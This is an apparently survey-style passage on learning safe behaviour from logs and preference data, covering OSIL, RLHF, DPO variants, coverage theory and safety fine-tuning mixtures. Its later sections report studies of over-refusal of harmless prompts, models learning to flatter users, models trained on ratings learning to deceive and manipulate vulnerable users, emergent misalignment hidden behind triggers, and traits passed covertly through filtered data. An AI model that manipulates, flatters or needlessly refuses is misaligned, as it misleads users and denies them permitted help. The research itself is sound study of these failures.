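OSIL first trains a cost model that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. Let $\hat{C}(\tau)$ be the sum of these numbers along a trajectory, with later steps counting slightly less. The model should assign a high probability to a labeled bad trajectory $\tau_N$ being worse than an unlabeled one $\tau_U$:

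$$\Pr(\tau_N \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{\hat{C}(\tau_N)}}{e^{\hat{C}(\tau_N)} + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_U)}} .$$

For example, this probability is 0.88 when the totals are 3 and 1. The labels don't show when something went wrong, so the model has to infer this by comparing many trajectories. If bad trips and ordinary trips both use highways but only the bad ones run red lights, the model learns to assign the cost to running red lights. The unlabeled log also contains unsafe trips, so some comparisons will be wrong, but its trips are safer on average than the labeled bad ones. OSIL then trains a policy to imitate the unlabeled log while penalizing actions with a high predicted future cost.

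On six DSRL tasks, OSIL's costs were comparable to those of a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad trajectories on one navigation task from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, results gradually worsened, but OSIL still outperformed the other imitation methods. They attribute the decline to smaller sets covering fewer kinds of bad behavior. The model can also learn coincidental patterns from a small set. For example, if all five bad trips took place at night, it may penalize driving at night.

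OSIL's main limitation, according to Burnwal and colleagues, is that the unlabeled log must contain many high-reward trajectories. The log must also include some safe behavior to imitate. The unlabeled logs in the OSIL experiments also contained violations, so the results don't show how well five or ten bad trajectories would work alongside a log without violations.

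## Coverage in preference data for language models

OSIL learns costs by comparing trajectories, and developers of language models use preference data in a similar way. Each record in the log is a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ containing a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.

The usual assumption about how raters label the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as OSIL's comparison formula. Every response has an unknown reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

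$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A gap of 2 again gives 88%. The percentage depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

In this setup, safety is represented only in the labels. There is no separate cost or cost limit $\kappa$, so the guarantees for these methods are about reward. A policy with a high reward is safe only to the extent that the raters prioritized safety.

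### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. It first fits a reward model $\hat r$ that predicts the labels. It then trains the policy on fresh responses, which the reward model scores, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before this training began, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The second stage requires new responses but no new human labels. In the simplest case, the reference policy also generated the logged responses, so it is the behavior policy. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is then the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

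Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses in a pair have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model. That leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

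$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

A developer can minimize this loss on a fixed log, much as in supervised learning, without generating any responses.

### How probability reaches a response that no pair mentions

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two logged responses, so it doesn't determine their total probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and every pair in the log compares the same two, a clear answer and a vague one. Raters prefer the clear answer 88% of the time, and $\beta = 1$.

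| | Clear, safe answer | Vague, safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Policy 1 | 79.3% | 10.7% | 10% |
| Policy 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% |

Policies 1 and 2 both make the clear answer 7.4 times as likely as the vague one, which fits the labels exactly. They therefore have the same DPO loss, the lowest possible. More comparisons of the same two answers would not favor policy 1 over policy 2.

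RLHF limits the damage in this example. If the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 2, fitting the labels requires a score of 2 for the clear answer and 0 for the vague one. The harmful answer can score at most 2, so the RLHF solution gives it a probability of at most 16%. Nothing in the labels shows that this answer is harmful, so the answer's probability may still rise above 10%. But if it became common, it would appear in the fresh responses and increase the KL penalty.

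The policy that DPO reaches depends on how the network generalizes from the logged responses to the others. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this generalization helps. Three responses have rewards that are linear in known features, and the log covers only two of the responses. The published weights make the missing response the worst of the three, so they are probably in the wrong order. With the weights reversed, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the missing response is the best. If each response starts with probability one third and $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the missing response to 99% and lowers both logged responses, including the one that raters preferred.

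The extrapolation is correct only if the linear assumption holds. If the three responses give little, some and complete detail about a dangerous chemical, and raters prefer some detail to little, the same extrapolation would rank complete detail highest, although no rater approved of it. In another simulation, Song and colleagues removed the shared features, so data about one response gave no information about the others. The log covered 250 of 500 responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the 250 that were not in the log.

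### Global coverage and fresh responses

Song and colleagues proved that DPO has no performance guarantee without all-policy coverage, which they call global coverage. Their construction also has three responses, but here the reference policy never produces the third. Let $r$ be the true reward, scaled so that $Z = 1$. Consider a policy whose implied reward is too low by the same small amount $e$ for both logged responses:

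$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} = r(y_i) - e, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

This policy ranks the two logged responses correctly and has a small error on the log. Under the optimal policy, the probabilities of those two responses sum to 1. This policy multiplies each of them by $e^{-e/\beta}$ and gives the remaining probability to the third response, which gets 63% if $e$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. The reference policy never produces the third response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

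The KL term makes the loss infinite whether or not the third response is harmful. For safety, the 63% is more worrying because it goes to a response that nobody has evaluated.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the coefficient is finite, but it is far too large to be useful. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. As with the endpoints of the branching tree, some policy therefore has a coefficient at least that large.

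RLHF needs only what Song and colleagues call local coverage, which is coverage of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in size, the RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data needn't cover policies farther away. Local coverage is still demanding. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the allowed divergence is 20, which includes a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of about one in 500 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of a single good policy isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

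Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each training step, it computes the DPO loss on logged pairs, then generates new responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. It needs no reward model or new labels. In a test on summarizing online posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 instead of 69. Its win rate was still below that of standard RLHF. The new responses show how often the policy produces something new, but not whether it is safe, and Song and colleagues note that the method may not address toxic output.

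Other researchers still treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two have the same solutions if DPO can choose only among policies that some permitted reward model would produce. In the three-response example, limiting scores to between 0 and 2 would rule out policy 2. The results of Song and colleagues apply when DPO has no such restriction, which is closer to how developers use it with a neural network.

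### A penalty that grows with the coverage coefficient

A different penalty can provide a stronger guarantee without fresh responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes $\chi$PO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and also clips extreme values.

The extra $z$ corresponds to a penalty on the average ratio,

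$$\bar C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average version of the concentrability coefficient. To see why this helps, let $\epsilon$ be the typical error of the learned rewards on logged responses. For responses from $\pi$, the error can grow to about $\epsilon\sqrt{\bar C_\pi}$. A policy can therefore look better than it is by about that much, but it pays a penalty of $\beta\bar C_\pi$, and

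$$\epsilon\sqrt{\bar C_\pi} - \beta\,\bar C_\pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for any value of $\bar C_\pi$. The policy gains almost nothing by moving to responses with little data. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, which is too slow to offset an error that grows with its square root.

This makes $\chi$PO a pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\beta$, it does nearly as well as any well-covered policy $\pi'$:

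$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C_{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the gaps between implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $e^{2R}$ can be large. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, where labels carry little information about how much better one response is when raters almost always prefer it. The best $\beta$ also depends on the unknown coverage of $\pi'$. A default $\beta$ works for every $\pi'$, but the loss then grows with $\bar C_{\pi'}$ instead of its square root.

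An example from the paper shows the difference between the two penalties. For one prompt, the reference policy gives a standard answer with a reward of 1/2 half the time. It gives two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. With $n = 10{,}000$ pairs in the log, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the learner may then guess wrongly which of them is good. If it guesses wrongly and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO gives the bad rare answer 69% of the time and $\chi$PO gives it about 0.05% of the time. DPO also makes the standard answer less likely than it was before training, although that answer beats the worthless one in the log.

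Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 would largely fix DPO in this example, but Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every $\beta$. A common remedy, which Chen, Li and colleagues use, is to add a term that imitates logged responses. This fails in that construction too. Earlier guarantees for the remedy assume that any mixture of two candidate policies is also a candidate, which isn't true of neural networks with a fixed architecture.

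Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same kind of summarization task with a model of about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summaries to a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

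With ordinary settings, the two methods perform about equally. $\chi$PO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, when the policy can move further from the logged data. The test measured the quality of summaries, not their safety.

The guarantee also depends on raters behaving as if each response had a single reward, which groups of raters may not do. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. When such cycles are possible, the natural target is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved that covering such a policy is not enough for any algorithm to find it, however many pairs the log contains. The log must also cover policies that do well against the one the learner chooses.

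Changing the penalty doesn't remove every weakness of DPO. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) studied losses that compare an increasing function of the two ratios, as do DPO and, apart from its clipping, $\chi$PO. They proved that if minimizing such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal. For example, if raters prefer a safe answer 80% of the time and the reference already gives it 80% of the time, DPO with $\beta = 1$ trains the policy to give it 94% of the time. That is an error if the policy should match the raters' preferences, as Hu and colleagues assume, but a developer who wants the safe answer every time may welcome it.

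### What the base model can already produce

In RLHF and similar methods, the model learns from responses it generates during training. Training starts from the base model, which is therefore the first behavior policy. What the base model can already produce limits what later training can reinforce.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. For a target policy $\pi$ and a base model $\hat\pi$, it is the share of the target's responses that the target produces at least $N$ times as often as the base model does:

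$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Suppose the target gives a particular safe explanation half the time and the base model gives it one time in 1,000. The ratio of these probabilities is 500, so this explanation counts as missing at $N = 100$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

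The profile depends in turn on the pre-training text, which must contain good responses often enough. Pre-training success is usually measured by how well the model predicts the next token, but this can be a poor guide to coverage. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the model's predictions kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

A language model can start with good coverage and lose it during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind common methods for training language models with rewards. They construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training steadily raises the average reward, but the probability of the best response falls to almost zero, and REINFORCE then takes exponentially long to recover.

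For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. REINFORCE raises a response's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The second response's score therefore rises about twice as fast as the best one's, because the model produces it three times as often.

A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve enough, and a weak penalty has little effect until the probability of the best response is almost zero. Huang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty works if the developer regularly replaces the reference model with the latest policy. The number of samples and training steps needed then depends on the base model's coverage. Their proof covers simplified versions of several popular algorithms and assumes that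 the model's features stay fixed during training and that the reward is correct. If the reward model is learned from a log, updating the reference would let the policy drift farther from the responses that the log covers.

When the base model almost never produces the desired behavior, training on rewards has nothing to reinforce. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models received a reward only for producing a target quotation. Models that lacked coverage of the quotation, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, never learned it. This result fits a prominent view, summarized in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successful behaviors more likely. Base models often catch up with their trained versions when both can make many attempts.

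The same limit applies to safe behavior. Suppose a user in crisis makes a dangerous request, and the desired response declines it and tells the user where to get help. If the base model almost never responds this way, the developer needs demonstrations from people or other models.

### Who wrote the responses

Borrowing responses from better models seems an obvious way to improve coverage, but with DPO it can make a model less safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several sources of preference pairs for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After the same supervised fine-tuning, each model trained with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. Wang and colleagues then made 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harm score. The averages in the table are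 calculated from their results for the six models:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from an existing dataset | the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models of similar size | worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
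| Human-labeled pair from an existing dataset | same pair | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models | worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model chose the best and worst responses in the three rows that mention them. Training on a model's own responses gave the lowest attack success for all six models. Wang and colleagues also trained on general prompts, where the source of the responses made little difference. Each model's average score on five standard benchmarks varied by no more than 0.02 between sources. In a repeat of the safety test with prompts from another dataset, training on the models' own responses again did best.

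The top three rows differ from the bottom row in both the source of the responses and how the preferred response was chosen. In the top three rows, the outside response always counted as preferred, even if the model's own response was just as safe. In the bottom row, a reward model judged both responses. The rows that used a reward model with responses from several models are a fairer test of the source's effect, and there the difference is 8 to 14 percentage points instead of about 40.

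The result also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second attack success rate based on keywords, a method that typically looks for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, pairs from eleven models did at least as well as a model's own pairs on all six models. The average attack success rate was 36% with pairs from eleven models and 54% with a model's own pairs. Some responses from the self-trained models may have been harmless but lacked a standard refusal phrase.

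Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial cues. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from a model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When one behavior policy wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, a model can fit the labels by learning which policy wrote each response, without learning what is safe. Across the datasets, attacks succeeded least often when preferred and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are too hard to separate may contain little information about safety.

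The exact cue remains unknown. One set of pairs had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate changed to 49% when the responses were matched for average length, 60% when formatting differences were removed, and 53% when the responses were matched for relevance to the prompt. The evidence for the explanation is therefore mainly a correlation between separability and attack success.

### When both responses are refusals

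A model's own responses can also make poor training pairs if they are too similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be much worse.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. A simplified explanation is to suppose that a model places "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a scale of agreement. The direction from "Never" to "No" also points toward "Yes", so a training step in that direction raises the probability of "Yes" most.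 Real models represent words in many dimensions, but Razin and colleagues likewise found that responses gain probability when they align with the difference between the preferred and rejected ones.

They then tested the effect on safety training. Two models that already refused most unsafe requests each generated two responses per prompt, and refusals counted as better. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As in the three-response example, these pairs contained no evidence against the harmful response. DPO training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts.

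Filtering the preference pairs prevented this drop in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

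Human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models also avoided the problem, which seems to contradict *More is Less*. Both experiments used self-generated pairs, but Razin and colleagues compared two responses from models that usually refused, so most pairs had no difference in safety. Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, which makes a difference in safety more likely. Together, the results support using pairs that differ in safety but are similar in style, whichever model wrote them.

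Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger or more recent models. The conditions for likelihood displacement could become more common as models get safer. If a model refuses 95% of unsafe requests and its responses are independent, about 90% of the pairs it generates for such requests will be two refusals.

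## Safe, unsafe and over-cautious examples in language model fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates every logged response and has no rejected response to compare it with. The people and models that wrote the responses therefore directly determine how cautious the model becomes. They may have been too lax and helped with dangerous requests, or too strict and refused harmless ones. Developers adjust the model's caution by choosing how many safe, unsafe and over-cautious examples to include.

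### How many refusals to add

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 dangerous requests with safe responses to a set of 20,000 general instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. Without the added examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2% to 5% of the training data, reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

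The drawback was that a model fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the log, gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

A small share of a log can have such a large effect because a clone follows the logged responses to similar prompts. Suppose nearly every logged prompt that contains the word "kill" comes with a refusal. A clone that relies on that word will also refuse to explain how to kill weeds, however many ordinary requests the rest of the log contains. The log lacks examples of harmless requests that contain alarming words and receive normal answers.

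Adding such requests helps. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues that models had learned to associate with refusal and built harmless training examples around them. These examples reduced needless refusals much more than generic instructions did. The form of a request also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse dangerous questions ("How do I...") complied with dangerous instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

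The wording of the safe response also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both together. With 256 to 2,048 safety examples, models trained only on explanations had the lowest rates of false refusal. One plausible reason is that a model can attach a stock refusal to a keyword but has to fit an explanation to the particular request.

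Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the proportions more systematically in a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and changed only the amount of general data. The table converts their percentages into counts and adds the share of refusals:

| General data | Refusals | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
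|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

More general data sharply reduced needless refusals with little loss of safety. Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40%, but the last three rows differ by only one or two prompts, and they trained just one model per mixture. They later tested their final model, with 48% general data, on larger sets. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

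The best share of refusals in one log isn't necessarily the best in another. In the LLaMA experiment, safety examples made up 9% of the log, and the model was over-cautious on more than half of the harmless prompts. In the Manacá experiment, refusals made up 76% of the log, and the model refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The models and test prompts differed, and the Manacá log also contained helpful answers chosen to prevent blind refusal. In an earlier round, these answers increased from 145 to 280, partly through repeated examples about people in crisis, and needless refusals fell from 8 to 4 of 34, although the share of general data hardly changed.

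### Safety data that make a model less safe

A dataset can carry the label "safety data" and still contain lax responses. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks such as math and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows how often the models then responded unsafely to harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks:

| Training data | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
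|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| Task and random BeaverTails examples | 59% | 50% | 88% |
| Task and selected BeaverTails examples | 14% | 12% | 62% |
| Task and random Aegis examples | 8% | 14% | 38% |
| Task and selected Aegis examples | 4% | 5% | 30% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, nearly tripled Llama3's rate of unsafe responses. They made up only 1% of the log, but they were probably almost the only examples in it of how to respond to a dangerous request.

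The selection method scores each response in the dataset by how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles known refusals rather than known harmful answers. It then subtracts the score of the model's own current answer. A high result means the dataset shows a refusal where the model now complies. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, the dataset response complies with a request to slip an insect into someone's food, a request the model already refused.

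The method selects only from refusals, so part of its advantage over random selection comes from discarding harmful answers. Subtracting the model's own score still helps. With BeaverTails examples, it lowered Llama3's rate of unsafe responses from 6.7% to 3.2% in a separate test. Safer models usually refused harmless prompts more often. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same trade-off, where each additional batch of safety examples brings less benefit and more needless refusals.

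### Harmful examples in a mostly harmless log

Harmful examples can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when only 10% of its fine-tuning data were incorrect. Such damage seemed easy to repair in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

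Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that standard tests can miss what remains. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and asked the trained models general questions that had nothing to do with code. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

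| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The overall share of bad examples more than quadrupled, but GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Based on the clone formula, this may be because insecure code made up nearly all the logged responses in coding contexts at either share, while harmless answers made up nearly all those in other contexts.

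The same thing happened when the good and bad examples had the same form. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment was 0.41% with the Python format and about 0.04% without it.

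### Degrees of harm and specifications at run time

Most of these experiments sort responses into safe and unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, also grades harmful responses as minor, moderate or severe. These grades could serve as costs, but a developer has to decide how far apart to set them. If minor harm costs 1 and severe harm costs 3, one severe response counts as much as three minor ones toward a limit on expected cost. If severe harm costs 100, the same labels lead to a much more cautious policy.

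Severity labels also don't predict how much damage an example does in training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares four kinds of bad training data for Qwen2.5-32B. Broad misalignment was highest after training on bad medical advice and much lower after training on dangerous advice about extreme sports, although the sports advice was the most openly harmful. Insecure code, the least openly harmful, produced one misaligned response in 1,600. The comparison used only one random seed, but in the GPT-4o experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, subtly wrong advice also caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A filter that removes only the most severe examples may therefore leave the most damaging ones in the dataset.

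Developers can train models to respond with intermediate degrees of caution instead of either complying fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, such as general information without dangerous detail. OpenAI compared this method with refusal training in two models otherwise trained the same way, and reported that the safe-completion model was more helpful and that its remaining failures were less severe.

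Other methods let the developer set the constraint level after training. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), the model receives the user's prompt along with a written specification of what is allowed. A game studio might permit violent scenes, while a school forbids them. The model is trained on a varied set of synthetic specifications. The paper advises letting only authorized users change the specification, and only after a review.

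Giving a language model a safety specification as an input resembles giving a control policy its cost limit, and probably has similar limitations. A specification that recombines permissions from the training data needs only the kinds of responses that the log supports. A specification stricter than any in training is more like a cost limit below the logged range, which SaFormer failed to meet until it collected new data.

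Language models have an advantage over robots here because they learn in pre-training what a rule such as "do not name specific drugs" means, so they may be able to follow it without any fine-tuning examples. They also rely on pre-training to follow a specification laxer than any in the log, since a model can't learn from refusals alone how to give a good answer on a topic that a new user is allowed to discuss.

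### Logs of real conversations

Conversations with deployed models are a cheap source of training data, and they reflect how cautious those models were. Bianchi and colleagues note that open models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals.

User ratings also shape a model's behavior, because people reward answers that please them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

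In 2024, Williams and colleagues studied a more extreme version by training models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize them and treated everyone else properly, so average behavior looked fine. Filtering out bad responses with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

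Ratings of this kind leave out much of what a safety target depends on. A user who likes a business plan rates it before knowing whether the business will fail. Most users see only one answer, so the log doesn't show how they would have rated a more honest one. Many users never rate anything, and third parties harmed by an answer can't rate it.

A model can learn to flatter users from a log in which every answer is correct. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes a correct solution to a math problem and the assistant praises the user and confirms the solution. The trained model also confirmed wrong solutions because the log contained none, so agreeing with the user fitted the data as well as checking the solution did.

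### Traits that pass through filtered data

In all these cases, someone could in principle find the problem by reading the log, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this isn't always possible. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these sequences sometimes developed the same preference, although the data never mentioned the animal. They called this effect subliminal learning.

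The teacher and student must start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version shows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $v$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jv$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J v$, and

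$$v\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in weight space, whatever the input is about. Each step on number sequences can also bring the student's attitude to cats closer to the teacher's. The argument does not apply to a student with a different starting point, because that student's $J$ is different. Strictly, the result covers only a small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that merely follows an instruction has the same weights as the student.

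The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4B, but in most of those runs it disappeared with further training (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

Their main finding is that diluting the training data with ordinary examples can make a student learn a behavior that it doesn't learn from the undiluted data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and collected 5,000 number sequences from it, all for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. A student trained on these sequences never answered in German. When they added 100,000 sequences that the ordinary model had produced for other users, the student answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned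 Michael and still answered everyone else in English.

Extra training steps don't explain this, because a student trained for as long on the 5,000 sequences alone still used no German. Removing the names from all the data eliminated the effect. This may be why an earlier study, which Clarke and colleagues cite, found that replacing a quarter of the data with sequences from a neutral teacher nearly stopped the transmission. Clean data weaken a trait if nothing distinguishes them from the rest, but if a name does, the student can tie the trait to that name.

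Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the process. In the original 5,000 examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

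$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

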